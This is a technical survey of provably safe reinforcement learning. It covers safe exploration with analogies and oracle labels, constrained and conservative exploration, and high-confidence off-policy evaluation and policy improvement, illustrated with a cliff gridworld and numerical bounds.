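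An environment's simplicity doesn't guarantee efficient learning if the learner can't exploit it. Li studies environments in which a few hidden states generate a vast range of observations, and proves that a learner with only a policy class can need exponentially many samples, even when a single distribution would cover everything its policies could visit. Methods that learn value functions can do better in such environments if their function class contains the true value function. This assumption, called realizability, is hard to check in practice. Steier warns that applying a linear bound to the features of an arbitrary deep network violates realizability and can produce misleading confidence. He suggests fitting linear value functions to data from a random policy and measuring their errors on held-out data. If the errors grow with the horizon, the features are inadequate and the bound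 doesn't apply.

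## Avoiding harm while exploring

Strehl and colleagues acknowledge that a PAC-MDP bound doesn't limit when an algorithm acts poorly or how poorly it acts. On the cliff grid, one bad step can be fatal. At the start, R-MAX ranks any action it hasn't learned about above every action it has. The agent therefore keeps stepping right, into the cliff, until it has done so m times, and m was about 1.7 million for this grid. Even with m = 1, the agent has to fall once to learn that the move is fatal.

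The agent can fall repeatedly only if someone returns it to the start after each fall. Otherwise, the first fall ends the learning. All four actions look equally good at first, so an agent that breaks ties at random has a one in four chance of jumping off the cliff on its first move. The theorem still holds if this happens, because the agent makes no further mistakes once it is at the bottom.

### Two grids that look alike

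No algorithm can both avoid the cliff and act near-optimally on every grid without prior knowledge. For example, a second grid might match the usual one except for a hidden bridge from the start to the goal, so that moving right reaches the goal immediately. Moving right has a value of 9 with the bridge and 0 without it.

Until the agent first moves right, nothing it observes depends on which grid it is in, so the probability q that it ever moves right is the same in both. To have a 0.95 probability of not falling on the usual grid, the agent needs q ≤ 0.05. On the grid with the bridge, an agent that never moves right gets at most 5.00 from the start instead of 9. With ε = 1, every such attempt counts as a mistake, so a PAC-MDP guarantee with δ = 0.05 needs q ≥ 0.95. These two requirements contradict each other, and the same contradiction arises for any δ below one half. More data about the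 other moves would not resolve it.

Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2021), in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, credit Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause with observing that safe exploration requires prior knowledge. The argument would not apply if the agent had another source of information about the move to the right, if the designer accepted a few falls, or if the guarantee compared the agent only with policies that the agent can establish as safe. In that last case, ignoring the bridge might no longer count as a mistake.

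### Safe sets and ways back

An agent needs some knowledge to choose even its first move safely. Roderick and colleagues supply it as a safe set of state-action pairs. No action in the set is dangerous, and each one leads only to states where the set includes at least one action, so an agent that takes only these actions never leaves the set. On the grid, moving left and moving down at the start form a safe set because both moves bump into the wall, but an agent confined to that set will never leave the start.

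The safe region of the grid has 19 cells. It excludes the cliff and the three slippery cells, since any move from a slippery cell may end in a fall. This rules out the edge route, so the best safe policy is the cautious one. Never risking a fall lowers the best achievable value by 0.70.

Many methods also require that the agent be able to get back from wherever it goes. Otherwise it could get stuck in a region that is harmless but offers no chance of reaching anything better. Roderick and colleagues therefore admit a state-action pair only if the agent can return from it to the initial safe set with probability 1. On our grid, this rule excludes the goal as well as the cliff, because the agent cannot leave the goal. To apply their method, we assume from here on that the agent can also move back up out of the goal, which changes none of the values.

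To expand the initial set, the agent must infer something about actions it hasn't tried. A common assumption that allows this is smoothness. Suppose each cell has a numerical safety score, positive if the cell is safe, and the score changes by at most 1 between neighbouring cells. An agent that measures a score of 2.5 where it stands then knows that every cell within two moves is safe. This assumption can fail at a sheer cliff, where the score drops abruptly. Bennett, Misra and Kallus (2022) also write in *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* that the methods in this line of work need numerical feedback and deterministic transitions, whereas transitions on the slippery cells are random.

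### Exploring by analogy

Roderick and colleagues use analogies instead of smoothness. Their example is a tightrope walker who practises on a rope a few feet off the ground before crossing between two tall buildings. The designer gives the agent a function that matches the outcomes of one state-action pair to those of another, and an upper limit on the L1 distance between their outcome probabilities. For the two ropes the distance is 0, so everything the agent learns on the low rope also applies to the high one.

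The agent also knows all the rewards in advance, and negative rewards mark the dangerous actions. But a walker who knows that hitting the ground is bad, for example, still has to learn which movements make them lose balance.

Their algorithm, Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE), starts with the initial safe set and works as follows:

1. Estimate the transition probabilities with confidence intervals, using data from analogous pairs as well as from the pair itself.
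2. Compute the policy that would earn the most reward if the transitions were as favourable as the intervals allow, and list the pairs it would visit.
3. If all of those pairs are in the safe set, follow that policy. An agent that is somewhere else in the safe set first walks back to the policy's path.
4. If some of them are not, go to pairs inside the safe set that are analogous to the ones in doubt, and practise there.
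5. Add a new pair to the safe set once the data establish a safe route back from it. Then repeat from step 2.

Step 5 requires the agent to know every state an action could lead to, however unlikely. ASE therefore assumes that every possible transition has a probability of at least τ, a known constant. On the grid, τ is 0.02. If an agent makes 150 moves on a practice patch of slippery floor and never slips, it can rule out a slip probability of 0.02 with 95% confidence. But if the slip probability could be as low as 0.002, a run of 150 moves without a slip would happen 74% of the time, so it would be only weak evidence that the agent can't slip.

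The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1−δ, the agent never takes a dangerous action, however long it runs, and falls more than ε short of the best safe policy on only a polynomial number of steps. Roderick and colleagues stress that a guarantee of safety with high probability at each step would be much weaker. An agent with a 0.1% chance of disaster per step has a 95% chance of at least one disaster within 3,000 steps.

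Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of bad steps is at most

$$\frac{H S^2A}{\tilde\varepsilon^{2}\,\varepsilon(1-\gamma)},\qquad \tilde\varepsilon=\min\{\tau,\;\varepsilon(1-\gamma)^2,\;1/H^2\},$$

where H is either 1/(1−γ) or the time the agent needs to travel between two states of a safe region, whichever is longer. If H is 1/(1−γ) and ε(1−γ)² is the smallest of the three terms, this is exactly the R-MAX bound. On the grid, travel time makes it larger. The assumption covers every region the agent might be confined to, and the worst is a winding corridor through all 19 safe cells, which takes 18 moves from end to end. The bound is then 47 billion steps, compared with 2.5 billion for R-MAX. Roderick and colleagues say that they didn't aim for a tight bound, so the factor of 19 isn't a reliable estimate of what safety costs.

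Near-optimality requires enough analogies, meaning that every state-action pair on the way back from a new safe action must have a counterpart in the current safe set at a distance of at most τ/4, or 0.005 on the grid. Without enough counterparts, the agent may stop expanding its safe set and settle for a poor policy, but it remains safe.

The agent is safe only if the analogies are correct. A slippery cell differs from an ordinary one by an L1 distance of 0.04, because 2% of the probability moves from one outcome to another. If the designer enters 0 by mistake, the agent can practise on ordinary floor, conclude that the edge is safe, and fall in 5.9% of its attempts.

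Roderick and colleagues tested ASE on a grid of five islands surrounded by dangerous cells and on a platform game in which a bad jump dooms the agent some time before it lands. They also gave the analogies to three ordinary algorithms. On the islands, R-MAX reached an average of 5,016 unsafe states, an agent that explored with random actions reached 915, and MBIE, an optimistic algorithm that heads for promising states, reached 85. In the platform game, the averages were 542, 768 and 83, respectively. Neither ASE nor versions of the other methods restricted to ASE's safe set reached any unsafe states in either environment, but ASE took far fewer poor actions than the restricted versions. Roderick and colleagues ran only five trials and did not test what happens when the analogies are wrong.

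### Asking someone who knows

People can often tell that an action is dangerous without trying it. Bennett and colleagues use this ability in an algorithm called SABRE. Between episodes, an oracle, such as the owner of a cleaning robot, labels actions as safe or unsafe. The agent can ask only about states it has already seen. On the grid, an agent that has seen the start can ask about moving right and learn that the move is unsafe without falling.

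SABRE needs a policy known to be safe, such as standing still or handing over to an expert, and a class of candidate safety rules that contains the true one. The labels eliminate candidate rules. An action is in dispute if some of the remaining rules allow it and others forbid it. The agent may follow a policy only if every remaining rule allows that policy.

SABRE deliberately searches for states where the safety of an action is in dispute. It temporarily replaces the real reward with a reward of 1 for each disputed state the agent visits, and runs an ordinary learning algorithm on it using only policies already certain to be safe. It then collects a batch of episodes and requests labels for the disputed actions in them. The new labels make more policies available, which lead to new states, so SABRE repeats the process once for each of the H steps in an episode. Finally, it optimises the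 real reward. Bennett and colleagues reject the simpler approach of pursuing the real reward from the start and stopping to ask about each disputed action, because nothing ensures that the agent would reach the disputed states quickly or ask few questions.

If the assumptions are true, SABRE never takes an unsafe action, and this holds with certainty. The failure probability δ applies only to near-optimality and to the number of questions. Up to logarithms, the number of questions is at most

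$$A\,H^2\,d_\Pi\,d_\theta^2\,d_{VC}.$$

Here $d_\Pi$ is the number of policies needed to cover everything the safe policies can reach, and it is at most S in a finite problem. The term $d_{VC}$ measures how rich the class of rules is, and $d_\theta$ measures how slowly disagreement shrinks as the remaining rules approach the true one. When the underlying learner is UCB-VI, an optimistic algorithm for finite problems, the number of episodes is of order $H^8S^4A\,d_\theta^2\,d_{VC}/\varepsilon^2$.

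With ten-step episodes on the grid, and $d_\theta$ and $d_{VC}$ both set to 1, this comes to 10,000 questions and about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ episodes. The grid has only 100 state-action pairs, so an oracle could easily label them all. The bound on questions becomes useful when there are too many states to list, or when ε is small. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the number of episodes by 100 but only doubles the logarithmic factor in the number of questions.

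SABRE is guaranteed to be safe only if its class of candidate safety rules contains the true one. Suppose the designer assumes that a move's safety depends only on its direction and the agent's row. The oracle correctly labels moving down as safe in the leftmost cell of the fourth row, because that move leads back to the start. Every remaining rule then allows the agent to move down anywhere in that row, including from the slippery cells into the cliff.

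Bennett and colleagues tested SABRE in a small environment with five-step episodes, where a low-reward path reveals the safety rule faster than a high-reward one. Their underlying learner was Proximal Policy Optimization, a popular method that has not been proven to learn efficiently, so the near-optimality theorem doesn't cover the experiment. The safety argument, however, requires only that the learner stay within the permitted policies.

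### Limits on expected cost

Many applications can tolerate some harm, and this is usually modeled as a constrained MDP, which limits a policy's expected total cost. Suppose a fall has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.05 per attempt. The edge policy's expected cost is 0.059, so the best permitted policy takes the edge on 85% of attempts and the cautious route on the rest. This policy has a value of 4.90, and the agent still falls on 5% of its attempts after it has finished learning.

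The agent can do worse while it is learning. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues, 2023) describes most online algorithms for constrained MDPs as offering guarantees on the number of violations. An optimistic algorithm assumes that an untried action costs as little as the data allow. At the start of the grid, it assumes no cost, so the agent may well jump. If the total excess cost over K episodes grows like √K, the average excess per episode shrinks towards zero, but the agent can still far exceed the limit in early episodes.

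To meet the limit from the first episode, the algorithm has to assume that untried actions are unsafe, so it needs a safe policy to start from. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Problems with Entropy Regularization* (Mazumdar, Wisniewski and Bujorianu, 2026) cites DOPE, a 2022 algorithm that ensures safety throughout learning. The paper's own method keeps the probability of harm within a limit throughout learning.

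### A limit on the probability of harm

In a reach-avoid problem, the agent must reach a goal and should avoid certain unsafe states on the way. Mazumdar and colleagues call a policy p-safe if it enters an unsafe state before reaching the goal with probability at most p. To write this probability as an expected sum, they add up the chance that the next move leads to an unsafe state, over every step before the agent first reaches the goal or an unsafe state. This gives the expected number of first entries, which equals the probability that one occurs because each episode has at most one. On the grid, the edge policy has a probability of 0.059, whereas counting every step spent in the cliff gave 0.35. The constraint is linear in how often the policy uses each state-action pair, so a linear program can find the best policy when the transition probabilities are known.

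When the transition probabilities and the dangers of actions aren't known, the algorithm estimates them before each episode and puts a confidence interval around each estimate. It then solves the linear program with the transitions most favourable to performance, but adds three times the width of the intervals to the estimated danger of every action. One width covers the error in the estimated danger, and the other two cover the gap between the favourable transitions and the true ones. If no policy meets the limit with these margins, the agent runs a safe baseline for that episode.

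With probability at least 1−2δ, every policy the agent runs is p-safe. The agent can still enter unsafe states during learning. With p = 0.05, it may do so about 50 times in 1,000 episodes.

The baseline has to come from prior knowledge. In every state next to danger, the designer must know an action whose chance of leading straight to an unsafe state is at most p/T_max, where T_max is the longest possible episode. With ten-step episodes and p = 0.05, that chance must be at most 0.005, but it is at least 0.02 for every move from a slippery cell. No action there is safe enough unless p is at least 0.2, more than three times the edge policy's actual chance of falling. The requirement is this strict because it covers the case where the agent is next to danger at every step.

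Mazumdar and colleagues bound the regret of this algorithm over K episodes by

$$\frac{1}{p-p_s}\,S\sqrt{A\,T_{\max}^3\,K},$$

up to logarithms, where p_s is the baseline's own probability of harm. Take 25 states, 4 actions, ten-step episodes and a million episodes. If p − p_s is 0.05, the bound allows an average loss of 32 per episode, although with costs between −1 and 1 no two policies can differ by more than 20. It becomes informative only with more episodes or a safer baseline.

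A second version adds an entropy term, which favours policies that spread their choices over more actions. Its regret bound doesn't contain the factor 1/(p−p_s), and the average loss in the example drops to 1.6. A baseline close to the limit is still a problem, because the weight on the entropy term contains the same factor and the agent keeps running the baseline until the confidence margins are small enough to fit under the limit.

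The test of both versions used a small problem with five states, two actions and a limit of p = 0.5. The best policy in that problem reaches this limit, ending in the unsafe state half the time. Averaged over five runs, both versions stayed below the limit in every episode. Individual runs may still have exceeded it, and a test with such a loose limit provides little evidence about stricter ones such as 0.01.

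### Doing about as well as before

Conservative exploration protects performance. Its condition, which *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) introduced for MDPs, compares the learner with a baseline policy π_b. After every episode k, with high probability,

$$\sum_{l=1}^{k}J(\pi_l)\;\ge\;(1-\alpha)\,k\,J(\pi_b),$$

where J is a policy's expected return and α is the fraction of the baseline's return that the learner may give up. Before each episode, the algorithm computes an optimistic policy and a pessimistic estimate of everything it has earned so far. If the condition would still hold after running the optimistic policy, the agent runs it. Otherwise it runs the baseline and builds up credit.

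On the grid with ten-step episodes and no discounting, the cautious policy returns 2 and the edge policy 3.76 on average. With the cautious policy as baseline and α = 0.1, each baseline episode exceeds the required return of 1.8 by 0.2. An episode that might end in an immediate fall returns 0 at worst, which is 1.8 too little, so it takes nine baseline episodes to offset one such episode.

The condition therefore offers little protection against falls, and less as the agent improves. An agent that took the edge in half its episodes and jumped off the cliff in the other half would average 1.88, which is above the required 1.8. The condition suits a business that can offset a bad day with several good ones, but not a robot that would be destroyed by a fall.

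The data cost is a one-off. According to *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023), an earlier algorithm called Budget-Exploration has regret of order

$$\sqrt{H^3SAK}+\frac{H^3SA\,\Delta_0}{\kappa_0(\kappa_0+\Delta_0)},$$

where Δ₀ is the gap between the baseline and the optimum and κ₀ is the loss the designer will tolerate. The second term is the price of caution. With a gap of 1.76 and a tolerance of 0.2, it is equivalent to running the baseline for 255,000 episodes. Halving the tolerance roughly doubles that, but it doesn't grow with K.

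An episode-wise constraint is stricter than one on cumulative reward. It requires the agent to perform close to the baseline in every episode, so gains from earlier episodes can't offset a disastrous one. *Uniformly Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) limits how much reward an agent may lose by exploring, and switches to the baseline when the agent reaches that limit. The exploration algorithm needs long uninterrupted stretches to learn well, so the method may combine parts of several real episodes into one episode's worth of exploration. Switching back helps only if the baseline can still earn reward from the state the agent has reached.

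Daoudi and colleagues removed the need for a model of the environment. Their algorithm, COPTIMIST, estimates the reward a new policy would collect by reweighting episodes from earlier policies, which requires the policies to overlap enough in the actions they take. If no earlier policy ever moved right at the start, the old episodes contain no information about that move, and the argument with the two grids applies again.

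Daoudi and colleagues tested COPTIMIST on a 3-by-4 grid with a trap, where neither it nor the earlier model-based algorithm violated the condition. The condition concerns cumulative return, so the agents may still have entered the trap. On a continuous task where an underpowered car has to climb a hill, the researchers capped the confidence intervals because the theoretical ones could make the agent too pessimistic. The agent still never violated the condition, but the theorem doesn't cover the capped version.

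## High-confidence bounds on a new policy from logged data

A designer with a log of past episodes can sometimes evaluate a new policy without running it. High-confidence off-policy evaluation takes the logged episodes, the behaviour policy that generated them, the new policy and a failure probability δ. It returns a lower bound on the new policy's expected return that holds with probability at least 1−δ. The designer can also specify a return and calculate how confident the data allow them to be that the policy achieves it. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) gives a method for both.

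### Importance sampling

Some episodes are more common under the behaviour policy than they would be under the new one, and others are rarer. Importance sampling corrects for this by reweighting the returns. Let $p_b(\tau)$ and $p_e(\tau)$ be the probabilities that the behaviour policy and the new policy produce an episode τ, and let R(τ) be its return. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_e[R]=\sum_\tau p_e(\tau)R(\tau)=\sum_\tau p_b(\tau)\,\frac{p_e(\tau)}{p_b(\tau)}\,R(\tau)=\mathbb{E}_b[wR].$$

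The probability of an episode is a product of action probabilities, which depend on the policy, and transition probabilities, which don't. The transition probabilities cancel in the ratio, so for an episode of H steps

$$w(\tau)=\frac{\pi_e(a_1|s_1)}{\pi_b(a_1|s_1)}\times\cdots\times\frac{\pi_e(a_H|s_H)}{\pi_b(a_H|s_H)}.$$

An analyst can therefore compute the weights without a model of the environment. The average of wR over the log is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's expected return. The derivation doesn't require the agent to see the full state. If the agent on the grid observed only its column, R-MAX's estimates would be wrong, but importance sampling would still work as long as both policies chose their actions from the column alone.

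In the ten-step episodes on the grid, the edge policy has a rescaled expected return of 0.26. Suppose the behaviour policy takes the edge policy's action half the time in every cell. Each matching action contributes a ratio of 2 and any other action a ratio of 0, so an episode that matches on all ten steps has a weight of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 and every other episode has a weight of 0. The estimate is right on average, but only one episode in 1,024 matches. A log of 150 episodes has an 86% chance of containing no match, in which case the estimate is 0.

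The number of episodes required by Hoeffding's inequality is proportional to the square of the range. With on-policy data, 150 episodes gave a margin of 0.1 at 95% confidence. With weights up to 1,024, the same margin requires 150 × 1,024², or about 157 million, episodes, and each extra step in the episode multiplies that number by four.

Bernstein's inequality does much better because it uses the variance. The variance of wR is at most its second moment, and one factor of w turns the average under the behaviour policy into an average under the new one:

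$$\mathbb{E}_b[w^2R^2]=\mathbb{E}_e[wR^2]\le 1{,}024.$$

A margin of 0.1 takes only about 0.6 million episodes, even with the second moment at this limit. Estimating the variance from the same data raises this to about 0.9 million under the usual form of the inequality. Each extra step now doubles the number of episodes needed instead of quadrupling it.

Averaging the returns of the matching episodes is valid here, because those episodes have exactly the distribution that the edge policy would produce. A log of 154,000 episodes contains about 150 of them, enough for the original margin. Weighted importance sampling generalises this idea by dividing the sum of the weighted returns by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of episodes. The resulting estimate varies less but is biased when weights differ between episodes.

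We can also reduce the largest importance weight. Actions at the goal and in the cliff have no effect, so we can define the edge policy to copy the behaviour policy there. All ratios after the sixth move are then 1, so the largest weight is 64 and the sample size required by Hoeffding's inequality falls by a factor of 256.

### Cutting off the tail

In most problems the weights vary widely, and the largest possible weight may be far larger than any in the data. Thomas and colleagues took 100,000 episodes of 20 steps from mountain car, the standard problem in which an underpowered car must climb a hill. The largest possible weighted return was over a billion, the largest in the data was about 316, and the average was 0.191. Bounds that depend on the range are useless here. The quantity cannot be negative, but its 95% lower bound was −5,831,000 by Hoeffding's inequality and −129,703 by an empirical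 version of Bernstein's.

Their solution is to replace each weighted return $X_i$ with $Y_i=\min(X_i,c)$ for some threshold c. This can only lower the expected value, so a lower bound on the mean of the truncated returns is also a lower bound on the mean of the original ones. The truncated returns lie between 0 and c, and with probability at least 1−δ,

$$\mathbb{E}_e[R]\;\ge\;\bar Y-\sqrt{\frac{2\hat\sigma_Y^2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}-\frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)},$$

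where $\bar Y$ and $\hat\sigma_Y^2$ are the sample mean and variance of the truncated returns. The largest possible weight no longer appears.

The last term is large if c is too large, and truncation removes too much of the mean if c is too small. Trying many thresholds on the same data and keeping the best result invalidates the guarantee, so Thomas and colleagues choose c on one twentieth of the episodes and compute the bound on the rest. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also states that the threshold must be independent of the evaluation sample. On mountain car, the best threshold was around 100, and the lower bound rose to 0.154. Anderson's inequality, which depends on the largest observed value instead of the largest possible one, gave a lower bound of 0.055 and applies only when all the data come from a single behaviour policy.

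Truncation helps when rare, huge weights contribute little to the mean. It doesn't help on the grid, because the whole estimate comes from successful matches, which all have the same weighted return, 1,024 × 0.28 = 287. Truncating these returns at 28.7 would reduce the estimate by a factor of ten.

The same method can support a business decision, though it takes a lot of data. Thomas and colleagues trained a simulator on data from a large company's website, where a policy chooses which advertisements to show each visitor. The existing policy earned 0.0765 clicks per 20-step episode and the new one 0.086. With 2 million episodes, the 95% lower bound for the new policy was 0.077. That certifies an improvement, but they note that one this small may not cover the cost of deployment. Adding 3 million episodes raised the bound to 0.0803.

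### Finding a policy that will pass

Usually the designer also needs to find the new policy. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015), the user chooses δ and a minimum acceptable return, such as the estimated return of the current policy. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Put one fifth of the episodes in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Search the training set for the policy with the highest predicted return, among those that seem likely to pass the coming test.
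3. Compute a lower bound on that policy's return from the test set.
4. If the bound reaches the minimum, return the policy. Otherwise, return "no solution found".

In step 2, the algorithm predicts the lower bound, given the size of the test set. A policy that looks excellent but differs greatly from the behaviour policy will have large weights and a poor predicted bound, so the search favours policies that can be certified from the log.

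With few training episodes, the search may pick a policy that did well only by luck. Thomas and colleagues reduce this risk by mixing each candidate with the initial policy. If the mixing parameter is 0.5 and the initial policy takes an action 40% of the time, the mixture takes it between 20% and 70% of the time. They choose the parameter by cross-validation on the training set.

The guarantee requires that the algorithm be allowed to return no new policy. Sometimes the data can't show that any policy is better than the current one, and an algorithm that always had to return a new one would be guessing. On mountain car with 50 episodes, the exact version of the algorithm never changed the policy.

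### Why only one candidate takes the test

Each test has a probability of up to δ of passing a policy that should fail. Testing two bad policies can raise the chance that at least one passes to 2δ. With twenty bad policies and independent tests at δ = 0.05, that chance can reach 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. To avoid this multiple-testing problem, the algorithm selects a single candidate before using the test set.

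Repeated use weakens the guarantee. Thomas and colleagues also describe Daedalus, which runs the improvement algorithm, collects episodes with the best policy it has accepted, and repeats. Each round fails with probability at most δ. The original paper bounded the probability of at least one failure over k rounds by min{1, 2δ}. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects this to min{1, kδ}. At δ = 0.05, the corrected bound reaches 1 after 20 rounds and guarantees nothing. If the rounds were independent, the bound would be 1−(1−δ)ᵏ, which stays below 1, but they share training data and the erratum leaves open whether that formula holds. A designer who plans 20 rounds can keep the total failure probability within 0.05 by allowing 0.0025 for each.

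Daedalus discards its test set whenever it accepts a policy. A variant, Daedalus2, keeps the old test episodes and so has more data for each test. But those episodes have already influenced which policy collects the next batch, and therefore which candidate is tested next, so the proof doesn't cover Daedalus2 after its first change of policy. Thomas and colleagues recommend it anyway, because they expect the error from reuse to be much smaller than the slack in the exact bound.

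### Safe and semi-safe

Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm safe if the probability that it proposes a policy that performs below the user's minimum is at most δ. They allow only the assumption that the environment is an MDP or a partially observable MDP, and the guarantee must hold however anyone tunes the algorithm's settings. A semi-safe algorithm would be safe except that it makes a false but reasonable assumption. They also call an individual policy safe when the data give 1−δ confidence that it meets the minimum, which they describe as a statement about our belief, not about the policy itself.

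The truncated bound gives a safe algorithm, while two common statistical methods, Student's t-test and the bootstrap, give semi-safe ones. The t-test assumes that the sample mean is normally distributed, which is approximately true for large samples. The bootstrap draws many new samples from the data with replacement, computes the mean of each, and uses the spread of those means to estimate the uncertainty. Thomas and colleagues draw 2,000 samples and use a version called BCa, which corrects for skewed data.

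To compare error rates, they drew samples from a gamma distribution with a mean of 100 and computed a 95% lower bound on that mean, repeating this 100,000 times for sample sizes from 20 to 2,000. The exact bound never exceeded the true mean. The t-test's error rate started below 5% and approached it as samples grew, while the bootstrap's stayed around 5%. Thomas later ran a million repetitions, with samples as small as 5, and found that the bootstrap's error rate was above 5%, though close to it in most cases.

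Thomas and colleagues chose the gamma distribution because it has a heavy upper tail, as weighted returns do, but its tail is much lighter than that of their own mountain car data. Only about one in 23 million draws from this gamma distribution exceeds ten times the mean, while the mountain car data included a value more than 1,600 times the mean among 100,000 episodes. The experiment is therefore better evidence about mildly skewed data than about long episodes with very different policies.

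A heavy upper tail usually makes a lower bound too low, because most samples miss the rare large values. A bound that is too low is safe, but scaling the returns differently can make it too high. Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2017), in *Bootstrapping with Models*, found that the bootstrap was overconfident unless they rescaled returns to lie between 0 and 1. If returns run from −1 to 0, an episode with a weight of 0 counts as having the best possible return, so a log with no matches gives the new policy a perfect score.

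Thomas and colleagues tested policy improvement with δ set to 0.05 and the current policy's estimated return as the minimum. On mountain car, the exact bound found improvements with 900 episodes, or 400 with cross-validation, and all three methods reached an optimal policy with 5,000. They then ran Daedalus2 on mountain car, a 4-by-4 gridworld and the advertising problem. The bootstrap needed the least data, as few as 50 episodes, and the exact bound needed the most. On the gridworld, conservative policy iteration, an older method also designed for steady improvement, needed more episodes to make a single change than their plots covered.

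The measured rate of wrongly accepted policies was zero on the gridworld and in advertising, and below 0.6% on mountain car. These rates are low partly because the initial policies in these problems left plenty of room for improvement, so most candidates were better and few tests had a bad policy to reject. The advertising result also comes from only ten trials.

Improving the policy repeatedly made better use of the data than improving it once from a single batch. With 200 mountain car episodes, the approximate methods reached a normalised return of about 0.6 in one batch, but between 0.7 and 0.86 with Daedalus2. Daedalus2's later episodes come from better policies, which are closer to the next candidate and so give smaller weights.

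### Models and doubly robust estimates

A model of the environment can replace the weights. Hanna and colleagues resample whole episodes with replacement, fit a transition model to each sample, and simulate the new policy in that model. They do this 2,000 times and use the 5th percentile of the simulated values as the lower bound. The simulation can follow the new policy for as long as necessary without multiplying any ratios.

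A bound computed from a learned model is biased if the model is wrong. Hanna and colleagues tested this in a continuous world with cliffs, where position and velocity change linearly apart from random noise. They fitted one model with linear regression and another with squares and cubes of the variables but no linear terms. The second could not represent the true dynamics, and its lower bound settled well below the true value. An underestimate is harmless, but a model that overestimates the return, such as one that leaves out the slippery cells on our grid, would give a lower bound above what the policy achieves. More data would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

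They also prove a bound on the bias that depends on how well the model predicts the episodes the new policy would produce. But the bound scales with the largest possible return, and they found it too loose to subtract from the estimate in practice.

Doubly robust estimation combines a model with importance weights. Let $\hat q(s,a)$ be the model's estimate of the value of an action under the new policy, $\hat v(s)$ its estimate of the value of a state, and $\rho_t$ the product of the action ratios up to and including step t. The estimate from one episode is

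$$\hat v(s_0)+\sum_{t}\gamma^t\rho_t\big[r_t+\gamma\hat v(s_{t+1})-\hat q(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

The doubly robust estimator starts with the model's prediction and adds a weighted correction for every step on which the real outcome differed from the prediction. If the model is accurate, the corrections average zero whatever the weights are. If the weights are accurate, the model's errors cancel over the episode and the estimate is unbiased. The estimator is called doubly robust because only one of the two needs to be accurate. Jiang and Li extended it from one-step decisions to sequential problems.

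Suppose the model of the grid omits the slips, so it predicts a return of 0.28 for the edge policy instead of 0.26. When a logged agent following the edge route falls, the bracketed correction is a large negative number, and over many episodes these corrections remove the overestimate. With a perfect model, an episode without a fall would need almost no correction, so the estimate would vary far less than one from importance sampling.

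Hanna and colleagues bootstrap a weighted version of this doubly robust estimator. On mountain car, it and the purely model-based estimator gave tighter bounds from less data than importance sampling did. In the cliff world, the wrong model at first made the doubly robust bound worse than the bound from weighted importance sampling, which uses no model. The doubly robust bound improved with more data because its bias disappears in large samples.

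In small samples, weighted importance sampling is biased towards the behaviour policy's value. With a single episode, its estimate is that episode's return. If the behaviour policy is better than the new policy, the lower bound for the new policy can therefore be too high. Hanna and colleagues point out that this does little harm when the only decision is whether to replace the behaviour policy, because the biased bound should still fall below the behaviour policy's value.

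Hanna and colleagues recommend importance sampling with an exact concentration inequality when the guarantee must be strict and there is enough data. They prefer the doubly robust bootstrap when the model's quality is unknown. When the new policy is deterministic, they prefer the purely model-based bootstrap, because a logged trajectory gets an importance weight of zero if any of its actions differs from the new policy's choice.

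### Testing the premises

Errors in **the behaviour policy's probabilities** multiply over the episode. Suppose the logged agent takes the edge action with probability 0.5, but the analyst believes it was 0.45. Each ratio is then too large by a factor of 1.11, and a ten-step weight by a factor of 2.87. The estimate for the edge policy converges to 0.76 instead of 0.26, and with enough data even the exact bound will exceed the true value. The problem is severe in hospital records, because nobody knows how likely a doctor was to choose each treatment. Hanna and colleagues conclude that a model-based bootstrap may be the only option there.

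Counting how often each action occurs in each state gives an estimate of the behaviour policy, but this works only if the log contains everything that influenced the choice of action. Suppose an operator on the grid can see when the slippery cells are wet, avoids them on those days, and doesn't record the weather. Most logged edge runs took place on dry days, so they understate how often the edge policy would fall.

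**Overlapping support.** The behaviour policy must have some chance of taking every action the new policy might take. Thomas and colleagues prove that without this, importance sampling underestimates the return on average, provided returns are never negative. If the logged agent never walked along the edge, the edge policy's estimate is 0, so the lower bound is valid but useless, and an upper bound would be false. Estimates from a model require an assumption about the missing actions. In their mountain car model, Hanna and colleagues assumed that an action with no data leaves the car where it is, which made the estimates pessimistic. If a model of our grid treated unexplored cells as ordinary floor, the best policy under that model would walk straight across the cliff.

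Hoeffding's inequality assumes that episodes are independent. If 150 episodes consist of 15 groups of ten identical ones, the log contains only 15 independent results, and the margin is 0.32 instead of 0.1. A website that counts repeated visits by the same person as separate episodes has a similar problem.

An analyst who computes a bound after every new batch and stops when it is high enough adds another chance of error with each bound, even if the episodes are independent. A confidence sequence solves this by providing intervals, one for every sample size, that all contain the true value with probability at least 1−δ. The analyst can then check the interval as often as necessary and stop at any time. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) constructs such sequences for policy values, using truncated importance weights.

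All these methods need a stationary environment. Thomas and colleagues note that the environment in advertising isn't quite stationary, so advertisers often retrain their policies every day and the guarantees are only approximate.

### How the horizon limits every method

Part of the exponential growth in the data required is unavoidable if the environment can be arbitrary. Suppose two environments are identical except that one gives a reward of 1 after a particular sequence of H actions. The new policy follows that sequence, and the behaviour policy takes each of its actions with probability one half. Logs from the two environments have the same distribution until an episode contains the whole sequence. Any valid 95% method may report a positive lower bound at most 5% of the time in the environment without the reward. To report one at least half the time in the other environment, it needs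 a log with at least a 45% chance of containing the sequence. That takes 612 episodes for H = 10, about 627,000 for H = 20 and 7 × 10¹⁴ for H = 50.

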